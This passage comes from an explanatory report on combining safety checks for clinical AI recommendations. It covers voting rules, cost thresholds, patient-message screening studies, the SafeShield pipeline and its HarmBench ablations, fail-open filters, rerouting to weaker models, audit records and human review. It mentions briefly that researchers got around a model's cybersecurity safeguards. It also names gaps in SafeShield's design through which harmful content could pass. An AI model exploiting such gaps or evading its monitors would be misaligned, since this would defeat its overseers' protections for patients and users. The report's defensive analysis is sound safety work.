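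Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on what happens when the system stops. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever their results differed. A false alarm there delayed a train. A medical pipeline that withholds one good answer in seven may also withhold correct advice to call an ambulance.

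## How several verdicts become one release decision

Stopping a recommendation whenever any layer flags it gives the lowest joint miss rate, but it also accumulates false alarms from every layer. A developer can instead require several flags, give some layers more weight than others, or let one layer overrule another. This choice alone can determine whether a recommendation is released. In the warfarin example, only one of the four layers, the bleeding-risk estimate, flagged the ibuprofen, so a pipeline that requires two flags would release the recommendation.

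### Combination rules

| Rule | When the pipeline flags a recommendation | Effect compared with one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag | At least one layer flags it | Higher sensitivity, lower specificity |
| All flags | Every layer flags it | Lower sensitivity, higher specificity |
| k of n | At least k of the n layers flag it | Between the first two, depending on k |
| Weighted score | The weighted sum of the layers' verdicts or scores reaches a threshold | Depends on the weights and the threshold |
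| Sequence of gates | The layers run in order, and each verdict decides whether the next layer runs | Same as any flag or all flags, depending on what a flag does |

However much the layers' errors overlap, the any-flag rule is at least as sensitive as the most sensitive layer and no more specific than the least specific one. The all-flags rule has the opposite limits. If the errors are independent, layers with sensitivities s₁ to sₙ and specificities c₁ to cₙ give these exact results:

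any flag: sensitivity = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ), specificity = c₁c₂…cₙ

all flags: sensitivity = s₁s₂…sₙ, specificity = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…(1 − cₙ)

For k of n independent layers that all have sensitivity s, the combined sensitivity is the probability that at least k of them flag a harmful recommendation:

sensitivity = Σ_(j=k to n) [n! / (j!(n − j)!)] × s^j × (1 − s)^(n−j)

Replacing s with 1 − c gives the combined false-alarm rate. The table applies the formulas to three independent layers, each with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity, and to 10,000 recommendations, 100 of them harmful.

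| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | 90% | 95% | 10 | 495 |
| Any of three | 99.9% | 85.7% | 0.1 | 1,412 |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 99.3% | 2.8 | 72 |
| All three | 72.9% | 99.99% | 27.1 | 1 |

The two-of-three rule beats a single layer on both measures, but only because the layers' errors are independent. Voting also makes sense only when the layers check for the same thing, as three judges of the same policy do. A policy filter's pass is not evidence about bleeding, so it should not count against a flag from the bleeding estimate. When layers check for different harms, each one needs to be able to stop a recommendation on its own.

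A weighted score can provide that power if one layer has enough weight to reach the threshold alone. If the verdicts are independent, the weights can be based on how much each verdict changes the odds of harm. A flag multiplies the odds by s / (1 − c), and a pass multiplies them by (1 − s) / c. For the layers in the table, these factors are 18 and about 0.105. If one recommendation in 100 is harmful, the odds start at 1 to 99. One flag and two passes lower the probability of harm to 0.2 percent, two flags and one pass raise it to 26 percent, and three flags raise it to 98 percent. When layers share errors, this multiplication counts the same evidence more than once.

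Developers run layers in sequence in two ways, with opposite effects. In one, any layer can stop the recommendation, and the next layer checks only what got through. This gives the same result as the any-flag rule with less work. In the other, a first layer flags broadly, and a second layer checks only the flagged cases and can clear them, which gives the same result as the all-flags rule. Changing the order of the layers changes the amount of work and the delay, but not the outcome, as long as no layer uses an earlier layer's verdict.

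### A flagging threshold from costs

Once the layers' evidence has produced a probability p that a recommendation is harmful, the costs of the two errors determine when to flag it:

expected cost of releasing = p × cost of a miss

expected cost of flagging = (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Flagging is cheaper when the first line exceeds the second. If a miss costs R times as much as a false alarm, that happens when

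p > 1 / (1 + R)

If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the pipeline should flag anything with a probability of harm above 1/26, or about 3.8 percent. The RiskEval formula for when a model should answer is the same rule stated in terms of confidence. With a penalty of 25 for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if its confidence is at least 25/26, or 96.2 percent.

The derivation assumes that a flag always prevents the harm and that a correct flag has no downside. If every flag takes the same amount of a clinician's time, whether it is right or wrong, and R is how many times worse a miss is than losing that time, the threshold becomes 1/R, or 4 percent. Both versions require p to be well calibrated.

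For the three layers in the table, the probability of harm after a lone flag is 0.2 percent, well below the 3.8 percent threshold, so two of three is the right rule when R is 25. If each miss counts as 25 false alarms, this rule's total is 2.8 × 25 + 72, or 142, compared with about 1,414 for any flag and 679 for all flags. The any-flag rule has a lower total than two of three only if a miss counts as more than about 500 false alarms. That ratio is not extreme when a miss could be a fatal bleed and a false alarm is a call to a pharmacist. Clinicians and patients have to choose the ratio, because testing the layers cannot determine it.

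### Thirteen tools and 2,000 patient messages

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tried most of these rules on 2,000 text messages from patients in three US states who had Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The tools screened what patients wrote, not what an AI system recommended, but the problem of combining their verdicts is the same.

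Three physicians read each message without seeing any tool's verdict and decided whether it described a hazard, such as a child's overdose or a worsening addiction. They found hazards in 165 messages, or 8.2 percent. They agreed well even before they resolved their disagreements (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The thirteen tools included keyword rules, two text classifiers, a classifier of hazard types, a tool that recommends actions, and two settings of a controller that the care network had developed. The controller's designers had trained it with a penalty 25 times as large for a missed hazard as for a false alarm. The other six tools were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with and without retrieval of similar labelled messages. Newer models have since replaced all three.

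To work without a physician, a tool or combination of tools had to reach at least 80 percent in both sensitivity and specificity. The researchers based this target on the trial of an automated detector of diabetic eye disease, which achieved 87.2 percent sensitivity and 90.7 percent specificity. None of the 13 tools, 217 ensembles or 156 two-stage cascades met the target. The table shows how the rules traded one measure for the other. The figures for "either flags", "four of 13" and "seven of 13" follow from the published counts.

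| Tool or rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.7% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude or GPT-5.5, either flags | 38.2% | 82.5% |
| Claude and GPT-5.5, both flag | 23.6% | 90.9% |
| Best balanced single tool | 59.4% | 59.2% |
| At least 2 of 13 tools | 93.9% | 12.8% |
| At least 3 of 13 tools | 68.5% | 57.5% |
| At least 4 of 13 tools | 47.9% | 76.7% |
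| At least 7 of 13 tools | 18.2% | 95.1% |

Every cascade used the all-flags rule, which flags a message only if both stages flag it, so adding a second stage could only lower sensitivity or leave it unchanged. The two most sensitive tools caught 97.0 and 93.3 percent of hazards separately and 91.5 percent as a cascade. Putting the network's controller in front of Claude left sensitivity at Claude's 29.7 percent and raised specificity only from 87.1 to 87.4 percent, because the controller flagged 91 percent of all messages and so cleared very few. The order of the stages does not change which messages both flag, so the 156 cascades amount to 78 different pairs.

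The any-flag rule did little better when one tool's catches were a subset of another's. Claude caught all three hazards that Gemini caught, so combining the two tools added only false alarms.

Retrieval, which showed the models eight similar labelled messages, improved hazard detection on cases that physicians had written for comparison but not on patients' own messages. On the 41 physician-written cases, 27 of them hazards, it raised sensitivity from 81.5 to 100 percent for Claude, from 85.2 to 100 percent for GPT-5.5, and from 29.6 to 74.1 percent for Gemini. On the patients' messages, Claude's sensitivity fell from 29.7 to 21.8 percent and GPT-5.5's from 32.1 to 26.1 percent, while Gemini's stayed near 2 percent. Claude and GPT-5.5 also raised fewer false alarms with retrieval, so the examples seem to have made them less likely to flag messages in general.

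Basu and colleagues suggest that the labelled examples resembled the physicians' textbook descriptions more than the patients' wording. Colloquial expressions appeared in 59 percent of patients' messages, compared with 20 percent of the written cases. A pipeline tested only on the written cases would have seemed ready for use.

The researchers also built a four-part set of guardrails from published guidance on health AI. It combined a safety prompt, a content-moderation filter, retrieval, and a trained classifier that screened messages before they reached Claude. They tried seven versions of the classifier, and none reached the target. None could have, because a message counted as hazardous only if the classifier and Claude both flagged it, so the combination could not catch more than the 21.8 percent that Claude caught with retrieval. The moderation filter made no difference because the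 researchers assumed that it would pass every message in the test. The result is evidence against combining these parts with a rule that requires both flags, but it provides little evidence about how they would perform under another rule.

No rule for combining the verdicts could have made up for their weakness. Among the tools that gave a score, the best AUROC was 0.61. A rule can trade missed hazards for false alarms, but it cannot find hazards that none of the tools can distinguish from ordinary messages.

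Some of the researchers work for Waymark, a Medicaid care company, and the physicians labelled the messages as part of their salaried jobs in the care network that supplied them. These ties probably do not explain the main result, which is unfavourable to the network's own system. They may matter more for the recommendation to use the network's controller, or an equivalent classifier, as a first screen. At the thresholds fixed before the test, a simple logistic regression missed fewer hazards than the controller (5 against 11) and raised fewer false alarms (1,665 against 1,674).

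### Two workable settings

For systems in which a clinician reviews every flagged message, Basu and colleagues set a second, easier target of at least 80 percent sensitivity, with no minimum specificity. They recommend two settings that meet it. One uses the logistic regression with a stricter threshold than the original, and the other flags any message that at least two tools flag. The table compares these settings with two alternatives, per 1,000 messages. The last column is the number of false alarms plus 25 times the number of missed hazards.

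| Setting | Sensitivity | Alerts | Hazards missed | Cost at 25 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, stricter threshold | 85.5% | 729 | 12.0 | 958.5 |
| Two or more tools flag | 93.9% | 878 | 5.0 | 925.5 |
| Logistic regression, original threshold | 97.0% | 913 | 2.5 | 895.0 |
| Clinician reads every message | 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 917.5 |

At the 25-to-1 ratio built into the network's controller, both recommended settings cost more than having a clinician read every message, because even a message chosen at random has an 8.2 percent chance of containing a hazard, which is above the 3.8 percent threshold. A tool saves money only if it identifies messages that fall below that threshold.

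The 244 messages that received at most one flag do not clearly qualify. The study calls them candidates for closing without review, but 10 of them (4.1 percent) contained hazards, which is slightly above the threshold. With so few hazards, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 7 percent. The stricter logistic regression did no better, because 4.4 percent of the messages it left unflagged were hazardous. At the regression's original threshold, the hazard rate was 2.9 percent, but only 175 of the 2,000 messages were left unflagged, so it would save a clinician less than a tenth of the reading.

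A hospital that considered a miss only 10 times as bad as a false alarm would reach a different conclusion. The stricter logistic regression's errors would then be equivalent to about 779 false alarms per 1,000 messages, fewer than the 917.5 from reading everything. However, the researchers appear to have chosen that model's threshold by comparing results on the test messages, so it might do worse on new ones.

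The two-or-more rule also depended mostly on two tools. The logistic regression and one setting of the controller each flagged about 91 percent of messages, and both flagged about 1,680 of the 1,756 that the rule sent for review. The other eleven tools added only about 76 messages and four hazards. Several of those tools were variants of one another, such as the same model with and without retrieval, so their votes were probably not independent.

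Basu and colleagues usually count thirteen tools, but in their table of alerts per 1,000 messages they describe the rule as two or more of ten. The alert counts match the thirteen-tool analysis, so the ten is probably a mistake. Anyone copying the rule would need to confirm the number of tools, because requiring two flags from ten tools is stricter than requiring two from those ten plus three more.

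The same workflow automatically escalates a message when seven or more tools flag it. It escalated 120 messages this way, of which 30 were hazardous, so three out of four were false alarms despite broad agreement among the tools.

### Verdicts that change what happens next

The rules so far combine the verdicts at the end. In many pipelines, an early verdict also affects what later layers do. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a system for small language models that makes four decisions in order.

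| Decision | Question | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | May this request enter the system? | Lists of harmless and harmful patterns, and a trained detector of manipulative prompts | Admit or reject |
| Routing | How should the system handle it? | Similar past examples and a language model | A handling instruction, for example for signs of self-harm |
| Evidence | Is there enough source material? | Whether retrieval confidence reaches a threshold | Answer with or without retrieved passages |
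| Release | May the user see the answer? | Two content filters, a comparison of repeated answers, and a check against the retrieved passages | Release, or block and substitute a safe answer |

Two details of the design could let harmful content through. A request that matches the list of harmless patterns is admitted immediately, even if the other two admission checks would have rejected it. And if retrieval finds no passage good enough, the model answers anyway, and that answer gets one check fewer because there are no passages to compare it with.

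To measure how much the connections between decisions matter, Zhou and colleagues kept the checks but removed the links between them. In one experiment, the system recorded its usual admission decisions on 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests but did not enforce those decisions. Interception of harmful requests fell from 81.5 to 54.0 percent, while refusals of harmless requests barely changed (10.0 and 9.5 percent). The size of the drop shows that the rest of the system failed to catch many of the requests that admission had correctly rejected.

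In the other experiment, the system wrote answers from retrieved passages but withheld those passages from the final check. On 200 examples, the share of correct release decisions fell from 96.0 to 69.5 percent, nearly all because the system blocked good answers. The share of blocked answers rose from 5.5 to 34.0 percent, while released answers were about as faithful to their sources as before (95.8 and 95.5 percent). Without the passages, the checker could not confirm that answers were supported, so it often rejected them. A hospital that gave a guideline to its generator but not to its checker would probably see a jump in false alarms first.

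### Why removing the last stage changed nothing

Zhou and colleagues also removed whole stages and tested the system on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, using 400 of them.

| Configuration | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.25% |
| Without the output stage | 0.25% |
| Without the input stage | 6.75% |
| Without either stage | 16.5% |
| Language model alone | 15.75% |

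Removing the output stage made no difference because the input stage had already rejected most of the requests, leaving few answers to check. Response times support this explanation. The full system took an average of 0.3 seconds per request. Without the input stage, the average was 4 seconds, with far more requests going through generation and the output checks.

When the input stage was removed, the output stage cut successful attacks from 16.5 to 6.75 percent. Removing one layer from a complete system measures only what that layer adds to the others on a particular test, and HarmBench consists of obviously harmful requests. The woman's question about her knee is harmless, so the input stage would admit it, and only a later check could stop the ibuprofen recommendation. A developer who dropped the output stage because of this table would remove the protection that cases like hers need.

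The 0.25 percent figure is also specific to the test. On the team's broader set of 600 cases, the system mishandled 45 of the 240 that involved harmful or manipulative requests (19 percent) and 36 of the 120 that tested the safety of outputs (30 percent). All of these experiments used one small model and no medical tasks, so they are better evidence of how stages interact than of how often a clinical system would fail.

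### When a check fails to run

A layer can also return no verdict, because a service is down, a time limit expires or the software cannot read the reply. The release rule has to cover this case. The layer fails open if the missing verdict counts as a pass and fails closed if it counts as a flag.

Some commercial tools have failed open by default. According to a 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering*, if the filter for its hosted OpenAI models was down or too slow, the service completed the request without filtering. The response carried the usual success code, and only an error message in a separate field showed that the filter had not checked the text. An application that did not read that field would have treated the answer as approved.

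OpenAI's guardrail library has the same default. If a check cannot run, for example because a developer misspelled a model's name, the library reports that the check was not triggered and continues. The documentation calls this "fail-safe", although the Swedish railway system failed safe in the opposite sense, by turning its signals red. The library also offers a stricter "fail-secure" mode that raises an error.

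Suppose a filter with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent fails to run on 2 percent of recommendations, regardless of whether they are harmful. If it fails open, releasing the recommendations it didn't check, its sensitivity drops to 88.2 percent. If it fails closed, blocking them, its sensitivity rises to 90.2 percent, but its false-alarm rate rises to 6.9 percent. These figures are averages. During an outage, a filter that fails open catches nothing, and one that fails closed blocks everything. An outage can also disable several layers at once if they run on the same service.

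A missing verdict can change a voting rule as well. If one of the three layers in the two-of-three example fails and the pipeline counts that as a pass, both remaining layers must flag the recommendation to stop it, and sensitivity drops from 97.2 to 81 percent. If the pipeline counts the failure as a flag, a flag from either remaining layer stops the recommendation, and specificity drops from 99.3 to 90.3 percent.

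Failing closed is usually right for a recommendation to take a drug, because a short delay does little harm, but it can be wrong when the advice is to call an ambulance. The pipeline can instead replace the unchecked recommendation with preapproved fixed text that includes emergency instructions. The same choice arises when a layer runs but lacks an input, as when the missing warfarin entry left the pipeline with no bleeding estimate. Recording "not assessed" as a third verdict, separate from pass and flag, lets the release rule treat unchecked drug recommendations differently from unchecked emergency advice.

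Even when every check works, a user may read part of an answer before the filter stops it. This could happen with Microsoft's service, which could send an answer in segments and stop when the filter detected a problem. The first half of a recommendation can be dangerous without the second, for instance if "take ibuprofen" arrives before "unless you are on a blood thinner". The system should therefore hold high-risk recommendations until every check has finished.

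### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

A system can pass a flagged request to a different model instead of blocking it. Anthropic did this on a large scale when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes separate classifiers for cybersecurity requests, biology and chemistry requests, and apparent attempts to copy the model's abilities. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered the flagged requests, and users were told about the switch. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously and reported that they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

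Rerouting makes a false alarm less harmful, since a weaker answer is usually better than none. Under the cost formula, this justifies a lower threshold. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and a wrongful reroute is a fifth as bad as a wrongful refusal, the ratio becomes 125 and the threshold falls from 3.8 to 0.8 percent. Consistent with this reasoning, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but trigger the classifiers anyway. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, the company trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but flagged more ordinary coding requests.

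The margin for health questions was wide at first. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and that an update in August cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85 percent. The company expected the change to help people trying to understand symptoms or laboratory results, and healthcare professionals with clinical tasks. Before the update, many of these users had presumably been getting the weaker model's answers to harmless questions.

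The current rules depend on the topic. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists Opus 4.8 as the substitute for offensive cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology and some work on building language models. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning are blocked instead. The classifiers also read files, search results and other material the model uses, so a toxicology report attached to an ordinary question could trigger a switch.

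In Anthropic's own apps, switching is on by default, and a label shows which model answered. Companies that use the model through its API have to turn switching on themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that without switching, a refusal arrives as a normal, successful response, sometimes with no text. Software that checks only for error codes could show a patient a blank answer.

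Only a classifier's refusal triggers the switch to the second model. If the first model is overloaded, the application gets an error, and if the second model is overloaded, the refusal stands. The mechanism therefore fails closed, and a hospital that relied on it would need enough capacity on the second model to handle a surge of flagged requests.

This kind of rerouting protects against misuse because the substitute is less capable of providing dangerous information, but it does not protect a patient from bad advice. A weaker model with the same incomplete medication list would probably recommend ibuprofen too, and it might make other mistakes that the stronger model would have avoided. When a recommendation could injure the person who receives it, it is better to reroute to a model or a person with information that the generator lacked.

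### The record of each decision

When a recommendation harms someone, investigators need to know which layer passed it and why. SafeShield records every decision, including decisions to let something through, in what Zhou and colleagues call a Decision Trace. Each entry includes which of the four decisions it covers, the rule or threshold applied, the evidence the stage consulted, the outcome, and details such as the time and the request's identifier. In one published example, a pattern rule rejected a request for bomb-making instructions before the model saw it. In another, a question about the capital of France passed moderation, was labeled "general question" and reached the user in 917 milliseconds. The researchers did not test whether auditors can use these records to find the cause of a failure.

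A record also has to identify the model that answered. When one model declines and another replies, Anthropic returns both models' names and the category of the refusal. For about an hour afterward, later messages in the same conversation can go straight to the substitute. Those responses lack the usual marker of a switch, so the software has to check other fields. *Fallbacks*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its model-testing software, says the software records which model produced each answer. Without that information, a test of Fable 5 could include answers from Opus without anyone noticing, much as Opus 4.8 answered some of the calls Yang had meant for Opus 5.

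Hospitals can't rely on the vendor to keep this record. Anthropic keeps traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, for its own safety work, and a stomach bleed may be discovered after that. The hospital's own copy would need to include the versions of the models and rules, the thresholds, and the patient data that each layer received. For the woman on warfarin, an entry that reads "bleeding risk: not assessed, no anticoagulant on file", unlike one that reads "passed", would lead an investigator to the missing prescription.

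Records can also show whether the layers miss the same cases, but only if every layer gives a verdict on each case. A sequence of gates stops at the first flag, so later layers never assess the recommendations that an earlier one caught. Developers can record the missing verdicts for a random sample by running every layer on it while still enforcing the first flag.

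## Human review of flagged recommendations

Escalating a recommendation adds another layer to the pipeline, and that layer is a person. Like a guard model, a reviewer misses some harmful recommendations and rejects some good ones, but a reviewer can also run out of time. Suppose a layer flags a share s of harmful recommendations, reviewers read a share r of the flags before release, and they stop a share h of the harmful ones they read. The share of harmful recommendations that the pipeline stops is then

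s × r × h

If the layer flags 90 percent of harmful recommendations, and reviewers read 80 percent of the flags and stop 75 percent of the harmful recommendations they read, the pipeline stops 54 percent of all harmful recommendations. In one set of results, Yang counted every escalation as a catch, which assumes that reviewers read every flag and stop every harmful recommendation they read.

A reviewer can also miss the same things the software misses. A pharmacist who checks the ibuprofen recommendation against a record that omits the patient's warfarin will probably approve it, unless she asks what else the patient takes.

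### When the review takes place

Review before release holds a recommendation until a person approves it. This can protect the first patient affected, but it adds delay.

A hospital in Shanghai uses this kind of review for prescriptions that physicians write. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the 123,914 prescriptions that the hospital's rule-based software flagged in 2024. A reminder let the physician carry on, a warning required the physician to change the prescription or give a reason, and a mandatory flag required a change. Reasons given in response to a warning went to a pharmacist if one was online.

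| Level | Flagged prescriptions | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The hospital did not assign the levels at random, and a flagged prescription was not necessarily harmful. The figures therefore show how often each kind of flag changed what happened, but not how much harm it prevented.

Pharmacists reviewed only 1,384 of the flagged prescriptions, about one in 90. If a pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds, the system issued the prescription, which happened in 295 cases. Pharmacists disapproved of 220 prescriptions, but physicians rejected that decision 60 times, and 58 of those prescriptions went ahead.

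Reviewing a sample afterwards can measure how often a system errs, but a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of 100 cases at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Penda's staff found no unsafe advice from the first version of its AI Consult tool in the 99 cases they could assess. That result is compatible with unsafe advice in up to about 3 percent of cases.

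*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger review, in which physicians examined 1,469 records from Penda's clinics between July and September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8 percent). At that rate, only about one in 3,000 random samples of 99 would contain none, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The two groups of reviewers may have used different standards.

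Reviewers working from written records can also reach different conclusions than someone who has met the patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied this at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, read a language model's feedback and revised the plan. A physician then examined the same patient and rated both versions without knowing which was which. Academic physicians also rated the plans for 59 selected patients, using the notes and test results.

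The academic physicians found errors 15.8 percentage points less often in the revised plans. The physicians who had examined those patients reported a drop of only 3.6 points, which could be due to chance. Many of the differences involved uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic physicians may have understood the long-term risks better, or the treating physicians may have learned from the patients that more aggressive treatment was unlikely to work.

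In the third arrangement, someone who has already decided receives a warning, such as a drug-interaction alert. Changing the decision at that point can be awkward. In early tests at Penda, the check ran when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, and by then the clinician had often explained the next steps. Penda moved the check earlier, to when the clinician finishes a section of the record.

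### AI Consult at Penda Health

In AI Consult, the clinician writes the plan and a language model, GPT-4o, checks it. This reverses the usual roles, but AI Consult is still one of the largest tests of whether people act on flags in routine care. A green tag means the model found no concerns. Yellow means moderate concerns, which the clinician can choose to read. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge but can then close without changing the plan.

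From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, it ran silently and recorded the tags it would have shown. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but their figures for the two groups add up to 39,579. Independent physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

In the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

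Results were worse in the first month, when clinicians in both groups ended 35 to 40 percent of visits with at least one red tag unresolved. Those with the tool were evidently missing many of the warnings or not acting on them. Penda made the software faster, appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues, and told clinicians how their rates of unresolved red tags compared with those of their peers. The share of such visits then fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4 percent in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13 percent afterwards. Penda changed the software and the coaching at about the same time, so the study cannot separate their effects.

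The physician raters found treatment errors in 68 percent of visits with a final red tag for treatment, 54 percent with a yellow tag and 34 percent with a green tag. The tag's colour had no clear relationship with the rate of errors in choosing diagnostic tests. A supervisor who reviewed only the red cases would miss the errors in the green ones.

Some of the measured improvement may reflect longer notes rather than better care, because clinicians with the tool wrote more and the raters judged only the written record. Two raters who assessed the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. Patients' own reports showed no clear difference. About a week later, 3.8 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others.

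OpenAI funded the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. Most of the other authors were from Penda, which had developed the tool.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial with more independent leadership. The trial randomised 103 Penda clinicians between April and July 2025 and followed their patients for 14 days. The Gates Foundation funded it, and the health organisation PATH sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial. Two authors held Penda stock options.

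Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. Failures included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned referral, or a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the data were compatible with anything from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. They designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so a smaller benefit remains possible. Expert reviewers rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes higher in the group with the tool.

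The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice in 918 safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Since clinicians ignored only 232 alerts, at least 484 of the unjustified responses followed the advice fully or partly. A hospital that counts any change after an alert as a success would therefore overestimate how well its clinicians respond.

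### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can also lead reviewers to accept advice they should reject. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured this bias in 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically.

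Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Other physicians scored each participant's reasoning without knowing which group the participant was in. The average score was 84.9 percent in the group without inserted errors and 73.3 percent in the group with them, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The physician's first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the group without inserted errors and 76.1 percent in the other group.

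According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent of participants in both groups voluntarily consulted ChatGPT. If the scores cover all six cases and the flawed advice did not affect the three cases with sound advice, scores dropped about 28 points on the other three. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it cannot show whether the flawed set of recommendations was worse than no advice.

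Similar errors occur in clinics. Of the 115 harmful recommendations that Agweyu and colleagues found in records from the first version of AI Consult, 67 also appeared in the clinicians' final notes.

Data from the Nigerian study show how well health workers filtered a language model's suggestions. The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient, and the researchers used GPT-5 to classify whether each change would bring the plan closer to the examining physician's. The health workers followed 37 percent of the changes classified as bringing it closer and 34 percent of those classified as moving it further away, which is only slightly better than rejecting suggestions at random.

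The physician's plan was only a proxy for good care, and the health workers knew that a physician would treat the patient afterwards. But they seemed unaware of how mixed the advice was. They said the advice helped them provide better care in 95 percent of visits and reported errors in only 0.5 percent, perhaps partly because reporting an error required extra documentation.

### Showing uncertainty to reviewers

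A displayed warning can make physicians more careful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians, again with AI training, worked through six cases, three of them with flawed advice. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

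The trial tested the whole display at once, so the benefit could have come from the general accuracy figure, the case rating or both. The case rating was the average of ratings from three models of different families, not a generator's own confidence. If all three made the same mistake as the generator, the traffic light could reassure the physician about bad advice.

A model can also express uncertainty by listing several possible diagnoses, but this seems to make radiologists more likely to follow incorrect advice. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports this effect in an experiment in which 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. A step-by-step explanation from the model improved their accuracy most.

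### How often clinicians override drug alerts

Hospitals have much longer experience with drug alerts than with language models. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found that physicians overrode 90 percent of drug-interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (2025), a larger review by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, found an average override rate of 79.8 percent, with individual studies ranging from 55 to 96 percent. The two reviews included different studies, so the lower figure does not prove that clinicians now accept more alerts.

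An override is often the right decision. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3 to more than 90 percent. Only five of the 44 studies assessed what happened to patients.

Allergy alerts can have even higher override rates. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) counted 101,492 of these alerts at a large Alabama hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9 percent of them. In 70 percent of cases, the patient had already received the drug, often after staff had recorded the allergy, so many of these alerts were probably unnecessary.

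Prescribers at one hospital overrode 98.5 percent of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, compared with 81.3 percent of all alerts that interrupted a clinician's work. Physicians there told researchers that they often expected a false alarm and picked a meaningless reason to dismiss it.

### Reviewer hours

The time that review takes is easy to estimate:

hours = number of alerts × minutes per alert / 60

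The table applies this to the 101,492 allergy alerts. The minutes per alert and the 1,600-hour working year are assumptions. Prescribers accepted 1,074 of the alerts, and the last column divides the total time by that number.

| Assumed time per alert | Hours per year | Full-time staff | Time per accepted alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 846 | 0.5 | 47 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 3,383 | 2.1 | 3.2 hours |
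| 5 minutes | 8,458 | 5.3 | 7.9 hours |

A reviewer may recognise a familiar false alarm in half a minute, but could easily need five minutes to check a recommendation against a patient's history. Basu and colleagues' recommended settings produce 729 to 878 alerts per 1,000 patient messages, which would take 24 to 29 hours to review at two minutes per alert.

Annual totals also hide busy periods. If 60 flags arrive in an hour and the only pharmacist on duty needs two minutes for each, she can read 30 in that hour. The share reviewed in time, r, is 50 percent, and the rest must wait or go out unread. Spending one minute on each would raise r to 100 percent but probably lower h, the share of harmful recommendations she recognises.

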